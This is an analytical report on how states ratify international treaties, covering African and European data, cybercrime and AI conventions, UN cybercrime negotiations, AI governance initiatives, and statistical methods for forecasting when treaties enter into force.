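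The West African regional bloc ECOWAS adopted a data protection act in February 2010. Unlike a treaty, the act didn't need ratification by each member's parliament. Since a 2006 reform, ECOWAS leaders have been able to adopt "supplementary acts" that bind every member as part of the bloc's founding treaty. A member can stay outside the data act only by leaving ECOWAS. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025.

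This removes the delay in ratifying, but each member still has to pass a data protection law and set up an authority. Nigeria passed its law only in 2023, thirteen years later. A list of members bound by the act would therefore have looked complete long before people in Nigeria had the protection it promised.

The next table shows how many members of each regional group had joined Malabo by July 2024 and Budapest by June 2026. For ECOWAS, it counts the 15 states that were members before the three departures.

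| African Union members | Number | In Malabo | In Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | 15 | 7 (47%) | 7 (47%) |
| Arab League | 10 | 1 (10%) | 2 (20%) |
| Others | 30 | 8 (27%) | 4 (13%) |

West African states have joined Malabo at about twice the rate of other African Union members. The data act may have prepared them by prompting them to write suitable laws. But they have also joined Budapest more often, and that treaty has little to do with data protection. A general willingness to join treaties, or a separate 2011 ECOWAS directive on cybercrime, could explain why they have joined both more often. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in Malabo membership about 8% of the time.

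Diallo says the experts who drafted the Malabo Convention proposed a body to follow up ratifications, linked to ECOWAS because its members already had comparable laws. Diallo has no doubt that this would have brought the treaty into force sooner. ECOWAS had 15 members, so it could have met the threshold of 15 ratifications by itself only if every member had ratified. Eight had not done so by July 2024, so comparable laws were evidently not enough to secure ratification.

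Of the Arab League's ten African members, only Mauritania has joined the Malabo Convention, as we would expect if the Arab convention had taken its place. But some of the others may have stayed out for other reasons. Libya, Somalia and Sudan have had civil wars, and Morocco rejoined the African Union only in 2017. A gap this large between the ten and the rest of the continent would also appear by chance about 14% of the time.

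### Whether treaties compete for members

Some African governments see the Budapest Convention as a competitor to the Malabo Convention, according to EU Cyber Direct, which itself considers the two complementary. Joining one treaty could make a similar one either more or less attractive. Suppose a treaty's benefits to a country are 14 and the burden of passing the new laws is 10, so the country gains 4 by joining. If it has already joined a similar treaty, it has most of the laws, and the burden of joining a second might be only 4. If the second treaty brings new partners and its benefits are still 12, the gain rises to 8. If it brings the same partners and its benefits are only 3, the country would lose 1 by joining.

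Malabo and Budapest fit the first case better, because most of Budapest's members are outside Africa. More African countries belong to both treaties than chance would predict, which is consistent with this. The Council of Europe also reported that in mid-2016 only 12 of 54 African countries had basic cybercrime provisions and many others were drafting laws with both treaties as guidance, which fits the first case too.

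The UN convention is a more serious rival to Budapest, because it copies much of Budapest's content and any state can join without an invitation. So far, it has had no visible effect on the rate at which states join Budapest. Nine states joined Budapest in the two years before the General Assembly adopted the UN text in December 2024, and five joined in the following year and a half. The rate fell from 4.5 a year to 3.3, but 3.3 is Budapest's average since 2001, and 4.5 was unusually high.

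Governments have also kept asking to join the Budapest Convention. Judging by their expiry dates, the invitations to Seychelles, Malaysia, and Antigua and Barbuda all date from mid-2025, after the UN text was complete. These governments probably don't plan to rely on the UN convention alone.

Kazakhstan has an invitation to join the Budapest Convention that is valid until April 2028, and its president has signed a law to ratify the UN convention. If Kazakhstan lets the invitation lapse, it may have decided that one treaty is enough. If it joins both, the laws it passes for one will probably have helped it join the other. The UN convention is not yet in force, so it doesn't yet provide the cooperation that Budapest does, but it could still draw members away from Budapest once it takes effect.

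### The deadlock over the UN convention's rules

A conference of the parties to the UN convention will oversee it, and the conference needs rules of procedure. A committee of all UN members met in Vienna in January 2026 to write them but failed. According to Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, members disagreed over whether civil society groups, companies and academics could take part.

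The European Union, Japan, Colombia and others wanted these groups to attend the conference, with automatic access for organisations that the UN's Economic and Social Council has accredited. Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted much stricter vetting and the right to object to any organisation. The United States did not attend.

The committee's Brazilian chair offered compromises, most of which would have admitted the accredited organisations automatically and let others apply, subject to states' objections. But the opponents would not let outsiders into the smaller technical groups where much of the work takes place. The African Group formally rejected the chair's last proposal on the final day.

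Those who wanted open participation pointed to the UN convention on organised crime, which keeps outsiders out of its working groups. Tennant considers this one of the main reasons that convention's review system is failing. The opponents replied that governments make treaties and should run them. They also wanted limits on what observers could say, particularly about individual governments. Informal talks have continued since January on the basis of a Mexican proposal, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

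Countries can still ratify the convention, and parties could exchange evidence without a working conference, but the deadlock leaves no agreed way to review what members do. A parliament that already worries about misuse of the treaty might want to see the rules before it votes. The UN also could not pay for a full week of interpretation at the January meeting, so Vietnam covered the difference. The next formal session is in January 2027.

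### A protocol before the treaty is in force

Governments are also preparing an addition to a convention that has not taken effect. According to UNODC, the General Assembly told the committee to negotiate a supplementary protocol that could include more crimes. The idea comes from the original negotiations, and Tennant reported in 2024 that it was gaining support among a Russian-led group of states that wanted the convention to cover more crimes.

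Russia's proposal would restore much of what the negotiators removed. Meduza lists eleven types of offence that were in Russia's 2021 draft but not in the final convention. Russia's proposals for the protocol include seven of them: terrorism, extremism, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, encouraging suicide, drawing minors into illegal activity and "rehabilitation of Nazism". Russia would also add surveillance powers and a general clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm, according to Anjum and Abdalla.

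Russia and China both want to criminalise some uses of AI. A Russian foreign ministry official quoted by РАПСИ described the offence Russia wants as the use of AI for unlawful purposes. China would criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. China would also make companies potentially liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services to criminals if they should have known about the crime.

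Such an offence could cover a fake video of a finance minister promoting a fraudulent investment, but also a satirist's fake video of a president. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's existing crimes don't depend on a particular technology, so they already apply to hacking or fraud carried out with AI. A new AI offence would mostly be useful for conduct that isn't already a crime, where it could also do the most damage to free expression.

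Other governments are more cautious. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States called the protocol premature and wanted the committee to decide first whether there should be one. Britain proposed asking whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties leave a real gap. Norway opposed new offences where technology does not materially change the crime. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly supported the talks, but Brazil warned against including crimes on which governments do not agree.

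Tennant expected the protocol talks to wait until the committee had settled the rules of procedure. But Meduza reports that the first of two ten-day sessions will be in Vienna in January 2027 and the second in New York in 2028. Propp says the January session will consider whether to negotiate a protocol, while the Russian official says negotiations will begin there.

The protocol could help the main convention gain ratifications, because Russia and China could pursue their broader list of crimes in the protocol while other governments ratify only the narrower convention. But legislators could also see the convention as the first step towards a treaty on extremism, and justice ministries will have less time for ratification while they negotiate the protocol. Both effects are guesses, because no government has publicly tied its ratification to the outcome of the negotiations.

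### Design choices for an AI treaty

Negotiators first have to decide whether to write one text or several. A single treaty that protected people from unfair automated decisions, restricted autonomous weapons and capped the computing power used for training would give health, defence and industry ministries each a reason to refuse. With separate protocols, a government could accept the protections against unfair decisions without accepting the other two parts. The UN's convention on organised crime works this way, and far fewer states have joined its firearms protocol than the convention itself.

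Splitting a treaty into separate texts lets governments join the easy part and ignore the rest. The Budapest protocols have fewer members than the convention, and Africa Intelligence reported that ratification of the African free trade area's later protocols has been slow. For frontier AI, a popular treaty on principles would achieve little if hardly any governments joined its protocol on limits. It is probably best to put largely unrelated subjects in separate texts, but to keep a demanding duty in the same text as the reward for accepting it. If governments could get advanced chips under one protocol and accept safety limits under another, many would join only the first.

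Which ratifications a treaty should require before it enters into force depends on what the treaty does. The AI Framework Convention needs five, including three from Council of Europe members, much like the Budapest Convention. That suits a treaty on rights, because a party can protect its own residents whatever other countries do. A cap on frontier AI might be able to start with only the United States and China, but without them even forty ratifications would leave the leading developers unrestricted.

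Negotiators could name the states that must ratify, but each of them would then have a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. Negotiators could instead require members that together hold, say, 80% of the world's advanced AI chips. Any country with more than 20% would still have a veto, but smaller holders would not. The rule would adjust as chips moved, but it would need a reliable count of them. Another option is to lower the threshold after a few years, as Convention 108+ does.

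An AI treaty is harder to keep up to date than a cybercrime treaty, because a numerical limit on computing power goes out of date much faster than a definition of fraud. Every party must accept an amendment to the Budapest Convention before it takes effect, so members have relied on protocols and guidance notes. Guidance notes are quick, but they can only interpret the text, so they couldn't change a numerical limit.

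Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without waiting for ratification, by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. Adding a new chemical requires ratification. An AI treaty could similarly put its computing limit in an annex that members change by vote, and keep ratification for new kinds of duty. Governments that object to rules made by others would dislike being outvoted. Negotiators could let them opt out of a change, but an opt-out for a country with leading developers might defeat the purpose of the limit. If changes to the limit required ratification instead, and members were as slow as those of the Malabo Convention, the limit would stay the same for nine years.

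## How many states have joined AI agreements so far

No state has ratified the AI Framework Convention, although 20 states and the European Union have signed it. The Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It was still the only party in October 2026, about 25 months after the convention opened for signature, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The Union is not a state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from member states.

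The Council of Europe's AI convention has 21 signatories and the UN Cybercrime Convention has 96, but far fewer states are eligible to sign the AI convention. The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) opens it only to the organisation's 46 members, the 11 other states that helped draft it, and the European Union. The Union's 27 members do not plan to join separately, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) concludes that "only the Union should become a party". Two-thirds of the other 30 eligible states have signed. They are 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the Union, plus Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

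Ten states could sign the AI convention but have not. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye belong to the Council of Europe, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru helped draft the text. Weak administration is probably not the reason, because signing takes little work and three of the ten (Azerbaijan, Costa Rica and Serbia) were among the first to ratify recent cybercrime treaties. The ten may object to something in the convention or see little to gain from it.

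### What the Union's ratification covers

Under EU law, an agreement that the Union concludes also binds its member states, so once the convention is in force, this one ratification will bind 27 countries. It will require little of them, because the Union will implement it exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records a vote of 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions. The Union, the first signatory to ratify, therefore had very little to change, but it had also made AI regulation a political cause, so the ease of complying may not be the only reason it ratified.

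The number of parties could later jump without the treaty covering any more countries. The Union wants 27 votes in the conference that will oversee the convention, one for each member state. If the convention entered into force with the Union and four states, the Union would have 27 of the 31 votes. The other parties might well resist, and they could block the plan because the voting rules must be adopted by consensus. If the Union doesn't get its 27 votes, the Council wants the European Commission to propose that the member states join alongside it. That would add up to 27 parties, all of them countries where the convention already applied.

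### The Budapest Convention at the same age

The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, had the same threshold. The table uses that treaty's recorded dates to compare the two conventions 25 months after each opened for signature.

| | Budapest Convention, December 2003 | AI Framework Convention, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the opening day | 30 | 10 |
| All signatures | 37 | 21 |
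| Signatures by states outside today's EU | 13 | 20 |
| Ratifications | 4 | 1 |
| Ratifications by Council of Europe members | 4 | 0 |
| Ratifications still needed | 1 | 4 |

Budapest got its fifth ratification three months later, in March 2004. The AI convention would need four more ratifications by the end of December 2026 to enter into force as quickly as Budapest did.

The gap in signatures mostly results from how the European Union joins treaties. Of Budapest's first 37 signatories, 24 are now EU members, and those countries leave the AI convention to the Union. Excluding them, the AI convention has 20 signatures to Budapest's 13. The gap in ratifications is more serious, although EU membership matters there too. Budapest's first five parties were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, all then outside the Union and hoping to join. Four of the five have since become members,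 so they now leave ratifying the AI convention to the Union.

The countries most like them today are the candidates for EU membership. Seven have signed the AI convention: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. They will have to adopt the AI Act if they join the EU, so ratifying the convention would add little work. None has ratified it, but four of the seven signed only in May 2025 or later.

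Eighteen of the 20 states that signed the AI convention also signed the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and they took a median of almost five years to ratify it. Albania took seven months and Canada more than thirteen and a half years. Only Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and San Marino ratified within two years of signing.

Nine states signed the AI convention on its opening day. If each had the same one in six chance of ratifying within two years, the chance that none would ratify in that time is about 19%. This calculation treats the nine as independent, which neighbouring governments with similar laws are not. Having no state ratifications is therefore somewhat slow, but it isn't strong evidence that governments have lost interest.

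### The British and American signatures

Britain and the United States both signed on the opening day, but neither has ratified. The British government has had at least two chances to name a date. In February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked in the House of Lords when Britain would ratify, according to the official parliamentary record (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). Lord Leong, the government's spokesman, talked about working with the Council of Europe and other bodies but gave no date.

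Lord Clement-Jones asked again in June, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not give a date either. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records her reply that the convention was "flexible and does not create new human rights obligations". She added that countries have broad discretion over how to carry it out and that this suits Britain's practice of leaving AI to the regulator of each sector.

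Britain has the capacity, since it has an AI Security Institute and an established regulator in most of the sectors concerned. The minister defended the convention, so the government is not openly refusing to ratify it. But if the treaty demands as little as she suggested, the legal work can't explain much of the delay. Low priority seems the most likely explanation. The government has also said that it would enhance existing laws and measures once it ratified, which would take parliamentary time. Britain ratified the Budapest Convention in 2011, nine and a half years after signing it.

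It is less clear why the United States has not ratified the AI convention, but unwillingness seems a better explanation than delay. President Biden's administration signed the convention four months before it left office, and the register shows no step since. A two-year wait would not be unusual in itself, because the United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention. But President Bush's administration both signed and ratified Budapest, whereas the current administration would have to adopt its predecessor's treaty and win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The government's recent conduct elsewhere also suggests unwillingness, including its preference for a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

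### What the convention requires for private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For other companies, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

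Suppose a private bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. A government that took the first option would have to make sure applicants had enough information to challenge a decision and somewhere to complain. A government that took the second option would still have to deal with the risks, but could try to do so through its existing consumer law.

Only three signatories had declared a choice by October 2026.

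| Signatory | Choice for private companies | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | Not specified |
| European Union | Apply the convention's principles and obligations | The AI Act, and possibly other EU law |
| Ukraine | Take other appropriate measures | Not specified |

The choice between the two options may matter less than it seems. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds them hard to tell apart because the drafters' explanatory report allows a party to meet its duty regarding private companies through administrative or even voluntary measures, without new legislation. Ukraine's declaration therefore does not prove that it will regulate companies less strictly than Norway. Ukraine is also a candidate for EU membership and might switch to the first option once it has adopted the AI Act.

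The convention's first draft, from June 2022, was stricter than the final text. It covered AI systems run by both public and private bodies, and it gave people specific rights, such as having a human review a decision. Stoyanova shows that the July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights. Civil society groups blamed the United States and other states outside the Council of Europe for diluting the text. Stoyanova notes that governments' negotiating positions are confidential, so any one government's influence is hard to document.

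Negotiators hoped that general duties would attract more members. A 2020 feasibility study gave this as one of three reasons for choosing a framework convention, which sets broad principles and leaves the details to each party. States as different as Japan, Georgia and Uruguay have signed the text, which gives that reasoning some support, but the ratifications so far give it none. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states respect the powers of their regions. Its flexibility over companies also partly makes up for this strict rule.

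### Why no African state has signed

No African state appears on the register because none has been able to sign. The Council of Europe lists the states that took part in the drafting, and none of them is African. Under Article 31, the organisation can invite other states only after the convention has entered into force, and only if every party agrees. An African government that wanted to join now would have to wait for at least three European states to ratify. Once it joined, it would have to help pay for the conference of the parties, like every other party from outside the Council of Europe.

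The absence of African signatures therefore does not show whether African governments oppose the convention or could carry it out. Whether any of them asked to join the drafting, as Uruguay and Peru did, or were invited is unclear. South Africa helped draft the Budapest Convention but did not become a member, so a place in the AI talks would not have guaranteed its membership. But African states have often joined Council of Europe treaties when allowed to, and 13 now belong to Budapest.

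African governments have been quick to support their own non-binding AI texts. Ministers from the African Union's member states endorsed its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024, two months before the European convention opened for signature. The strategy calls on governments to write national policies, build skills and infrastructure, and protect people from harm. A summit in Kigali in April 2025 produced the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

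A council of ministers endorsed the African Union's AI strategy for all 55 members in a single decision. Each state had to ratify the Malabo Convention separately, and only 16 had done so ten years after its adoption. The same governments were responsible for both, so the difference must be largely due to what each step required. Endorsing a strategy takes no vote in parliament, no new law and no money in that year's budget. The endorsements are good evidence that African governments want a say in AI policy, but weak evidence that they would ratify an AI treaty.

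### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined seven earlier AI initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of them.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
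| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| World | 193 | 118 | 61% |

Six of the seven were non-binding texts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20, a group of large economies, each issued one in 2019. The others were a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024). The seventh was the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention.

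A country counted if it took part in that group, whether or not it later signed the treaty. This largely explains the Eastern European figure, since almost every country in the region belongs to the Council of Europe. Serbia and Azerbaijan, for example, count as participants in AI governance, although neither has signed the treaty.

The sample also makes the gap between insiders and outsiders look wider. The experts found that the seven members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all seven initiatives. No other country could have, because only G7 members could issue a G7 statement. South Africa is the only African state in the G20, and no African state helped draft the convention, so African countries other than South Africa could have joined at most four of the seven.

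Two of those four were summit declarations, and the host governments chose whom to invite. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were invited to Bletchley Park and joined its declaration, which is evidence against the idea that African governments avoid such texts. Countries outside the OECD, however, can ask to adhere to its principles, as Egypt has done. Other African governments could have asked too, so their absence may be partly a choice, or their officials may not have had time to consider adhering.

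The experts left out the texts with the widest support, which were a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, and two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. They also left out regional initiatives, so a country did not count just because it belonged to the African Union or the European Union. If they had included all of these, almost every country would have been part of at least one initiative.

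Both ways of counting are defensible. The experts wanted to know who takes part when smaller groups of governments set the agenda, and a resolution adopted by the whole General Assembly doesn't show that. But most of the 118 countries never had a chance to join most of the seven agreements, so the figure is a poor guide to how many would ratify an AI treaty that was open to them.

### A seat for every UN member

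The United Nations dealt with the problem of invitations by creating bodies in which every member has a place. In August 2025 the General Assembly unanimously set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both of which the advisory body had recommended. The panel writes an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and impacts. Governments discuss it at the dialogue, share good practices and report serious incidents. UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that all 193 countries would have a seat for the first time.

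Participation rose from 75 countries in at least one of the seven initiatives to 193 in the UN dialogue within about a year. The 118 countries that had been in none of the initiatives had gained no new lawyers or regulators in that time, which supports the view that a lack of invitations had kept most of them out. Joining also required almost nothing of them, because the dialogue can't bind anyone and a government can take its seat without preparing a position. Capacity may matter again during the discussions, because a ministry with two people working on AI can't follow them as closely as a large one can.

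On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

A year is very little time to agree on a treaty. The Council of Europe began work on its AI convention in 2019 and opened it in 2024. The formal negotiations took about two years, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank, even though most of the participants already shared a human rights system. The UN adopted its Cybercrime Convention five years after the resolution that launched it. Governments could probably agree on principles in a year, perhaps with a body to review them, but a binding text would be much harder. A framework open to every country would at least make it easier to interpret which countries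 join and which don't, because no government could say it had not been asked.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows that an agreement can require very little and still have few signatories. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to have AI systems tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

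All four of those absentees have the staff to test an AI system or send an alert. The usual objection to foreign inspectors doesn't apply, because the words "where appropriate" let each signatory judge when it needs outside testing. The United States and China may still have wanted to avoid a French initiative, or any promise that could later become a rule. They also had little to gain, because the call offers signatories no exclusive benefits.

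It is much harder to tell why the other 185 or so countries have not signed. A declaration launched by one government often begins with the countries it approached first, and more may sign later. Many of the countries that have not signed also have no company that builds advanced AI, so a promise about testing such systems would have little effect there. The count of six signatures therefore does not show that all 187 remaining countries refused.

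### Rules on autonomous weapons

Refusal is easier to identify in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the 1980 treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

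The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both took part in the talks and have large diplomatic services, so they are resisting because they object to being bound, not because they were excluded or lacked staff. Similarly, many of the states that stayed out of earlier weapons treaties owned the weapons those treaties covered.

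The same objection probably helped delay the decision for so long, because these talks work by consensus and one determined government can hold them up. It may also explain the form the decision took, since a government that opposes a treaty could accept the new talks and still insist on a non-binding text in 2028.

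## What can be forecast for future AI treaties

The simplest way to forecast a treaty's wait is to divide the number of ratifications it needs by the number it gains each year. At the Malabo Convention's pace of 1.6 a year, a treaty that needed 15 would wait about nine years. The African free trade agreement was much faster. Forty-four states signed it on 21 March 2018 (Clifford Chance, *African Continental Free Trade Agreement Enters into Force*, 2019), and it reached 22 ratifications on 29 April 2019 (UCT Libraries, *The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) enters into force*, 2019). At that pace, about 20 a year, a treaty would have 15 in about nine months.

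The same 55 governments could join both treaties, yet the forecast time for one is about twelve times as long as for the other. A forecast depends almost entirely on which ratification rate the forecaster uses and whether that rate lasts.

### Why a constant rate misleads

In June 2017, three years after its adoption, the Malabo Convention had one of the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. At that rate, the other 14 would have taken another 42 years, but they took less than six. Ministries and parliaments need time to deal with a new treaty, so a forecast based on the ratification rate in the first two or three years will often be too low.

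A treaty that starts quickly can lead to the opposite mistake, a forecast that is too high. The African Continental Free Trade Area had 24 parties by June 2019 but needed almost six more years to gain the next 24, as the keenest governments had already joined and fewer were left to recruit. At the early rate of 20 ratifications a year, all 55 African Union members would have joined by the end of 2020.

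States also tend to join treaties in groups. Azerbaijan and Vietnam ratified the UN Cybercrime Convention in the same week. Scarpa, in *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements*, finds that countries' decisions to join are interrelated. A treaty's ratifications therefore give less evidence for a forecast than the same number of independent decisions would. If African governments had always joined the Malabo Convention in threes, its 16 ratifications would amount to about five separate decisions.

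A country's ratification rate from the 1980s may be a poor guide to its rate in the 2030s, because political conditions also change. Vignoli and Onderco found that, in democracies, left-wing and right-wing leaders took different lengths of time to ratify treaties during the Cold War, but not afterwards.

### One ratification in two years

The AI Framework Convention had one ratification, from the European Union, about 2.1 years after it opened for signature. It needs four more to enter into force. At the observed rate of 0.47 a year, the expected wait is 8.5 years, but a rate estimated from a single ratification is very uncertain.

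A Poisson model shows how little can be forecast from 2.1 years of ratifications. It assumes that ratifications occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the average number in 2.1 years is *m*, the chance of none is e^(−m) and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m).

The 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.025 to 5.57. If the average were 5.57, the chance of seeing one ratification or none would be (1 + 5.57) × e^(−5.57), or 2.5%. If it were 0.025, the chance of seeing at least one would also be 2.5%. These limits correspond to rates of about one ratification every 84 years and 2.6 a year, so the expected wait for four more could be anywhere from 1.5 to 337 years.

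The next table applies the same method to other records. The last two rows are for an imagined new treaty that needs 15 ratifications.

| Record used | Ratifications observed | Still needed | Expected wait at the observed rate | 95% range for the expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Framework Convention | 1 in 2.1 years | 4 | 8.5 years | 1.5 to 337 years |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | 3 in 1.1 years | 37 | 14 years | 5 to 66 years |
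| Malabo Convention | 16 in 10 years | 15 | 9 years | 6 to 16 years |
| African free trade agreement | 22 in 1.1 years | 15 | 9 months | 6 to 14 months |

More ratifications narrow the range considerably, but only if states decide independently. If states joined the Malabo Convention in groups of three, its range would widen to roughly 4 to 31 years.

These ranges are for the average wait, and the actual wait is more uncertain. Even if we knew that the AI convention's true rate was exactly 0.47 ratifications a year, the fourth ratification could take anywhere from 2.3 to 19 years by chance alone.

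The forecast is worse if only states count, because no state has ratified the AI convention. That record is consistent with an average of at most 3.7 ratifications in 2.1 years, so the expected wait for four states is at least 2.3 years. The wait has no upper limit, since the record is also consistent with no state ever joining.

A wait of 337 years is not a sound forecast, because the calculation uses only the number of ratifications. We also know which states have signed, when they signed, and how long the same governments took to ratify similar treaties.

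### States that have not joined yet

Survival analysis uses that information. Medical researchers developed it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Similarly, statisticians call a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty "right-censored", meaning that its waiting time is unknown but is at least as long as the time since it signed.

Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa report in *The Participation Dilemma* that early research on environmental treaties counted how many treaties each country had ratified. Most researchers later switched to survival analysis because it accounts for both whether a country ratified and how long it took.

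Suppose ten states signed a treaty three years ago and ten more signed one year ago. Of the first ten, two ratified in their first year after signing, two in their second and one in their third. None of the later ten has ratified. The method treats each year after signature separately and includes only the states observed in that year.

| Year after signature | Not yet ratified at the start | Ratified during the year | Chance of ratifying | Share still outside at the end |
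|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 8 | 2 | 25% | 67.5% |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 17% | 56% |

The last column is the product of the shares of remaining signatories that did not ratify each year. After three years this is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.83, or about 56%, so about 44% of signatories should ratify within three years. A simple count would give 25%, because it treats the ten recent signatories as if they had had three years to ratify. Counting only the ten older signatories would give 50%, but it would ignore the slow start of the recent ones.

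The eight signatories that joined Malabo took a median of nearly four years, but that figure leaves out the 13 that had not joined. A survival estimate would include their waiting time too, which would make the estimated typical delay longer. The method assumes that the states still waiting will behave like earlier ones that had waited as long, and it can't distinguish a government that is late from one that will never ratify.

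Researchers can also compare how quickly different kinds of country ratify. In *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*, Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024) studied up to 175 countries from 2016 to 2021. They used a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes a country's chance of ratifying at any moment if it has not yet done so. This chance was 71% higher for countries with an English-style common law tradition than for civil law countries, whose legal systems rest on comprehensive codes. If a civil law country had a 20% chance of ratifying in a given year, a similar common law country would have about a 32% chance.

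Fredriksson and colleagues attribute the difference to the Paris Agreement's non-binding emissions pledges, which suit common law systems. Neither Britain nor Canada has ratified the AI Framework Convention, although its flexibility might suggest that they would join relatively quickly. Two countries are too few to test the explanation, and the AI convention, unlike the Paris pledges, is legally binding, even if its duties are loose.

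The best available guide to when signatories will ratify the AI convention is how they handled the Budapest Convention, which 18 of the 20 also signed. After two years 15 of the 18 had not ratified it, and after about five years nine had not. On average, a signatory that had not yet ratified had a 9% chance of doing so in each of the first two years and a 16% chance in each of the next three.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the date each state signed. By late October 2026, the 20 signatories had gone a combined total of about 33 state-years without ratifying (two states waiting a year each make two state-years). For the Budapest Convention, 18 of the same states produced three ratifications in about 34 state-years. If the true ratification rates were equal, all three ratifications would be for Budapest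 about one time in eight. Ratification of the AI convention is therefore probably slower, but the evidence is weak.

Ten of the signatories passed the two-year mark by early December 2026. If all 20 now follow the Budapest pattern, there should be about 10 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.09, or 2.5, ratifications a year. Four more would then take about 1.6 years, until the summer of 2028. At half that pace, they would take until early 2030. This range is far more useful than 1.5 to 337 years, but mostly because it assumes that governments will treat an AI treaty much as they treated a cybercrime treaty.

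### Choosing the comparison

That assumption needs defending, because a different comparison can produce almost any answer. The African Union's treaty list gives these waits between adoption and entry into force.

| African Union treaty | Adopted | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace and Security Council protocol | July 2002 | December 2003 | 1 year 5 months |
| Protocol on the rights of women | July 2003 | November 2005 | 2 years 5 months |
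| Charter on democracy and elections | January 2007 | February 2012 | 5 years |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone | April 1996 | July 2009 | 13 years |
| Plant health convention | September 1967 | October 1992 | 25 years |

A forecast for an African treaty on AI and human rights depends on which earlier treaty is used for comparison. The women's rights protocol, which has a similar subject, would suggest about two and a half years to enter into force. The Malabo Convention, which also requires new laws and a regulator, would suggest nine. For a treaty on military AI, the closest match might seem to be the treaty creating Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Subject is the easiest feature to match but perhaps not the most useful, since the free trade and free movement treaties both concern opening borders but were ratified at very different rates.

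A fairer method is to write down the relevant features before looking at how fast states ratified each treaty. These include who may join, how much new law the treaty requires, what members get that outsiders don't, and whether the treaty threatens a powerful ministry or industry. The forecaster should then include every treaty that matches, even those that never took effect, because leaving them out will make the forecast too optimistic.

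Scarpa finds that regional environmental agreements are two and a half times more likely to be ratified than global ones. On that evidence, separate African, European and Asian AI treaties could gain members faster than a single worldwide one.

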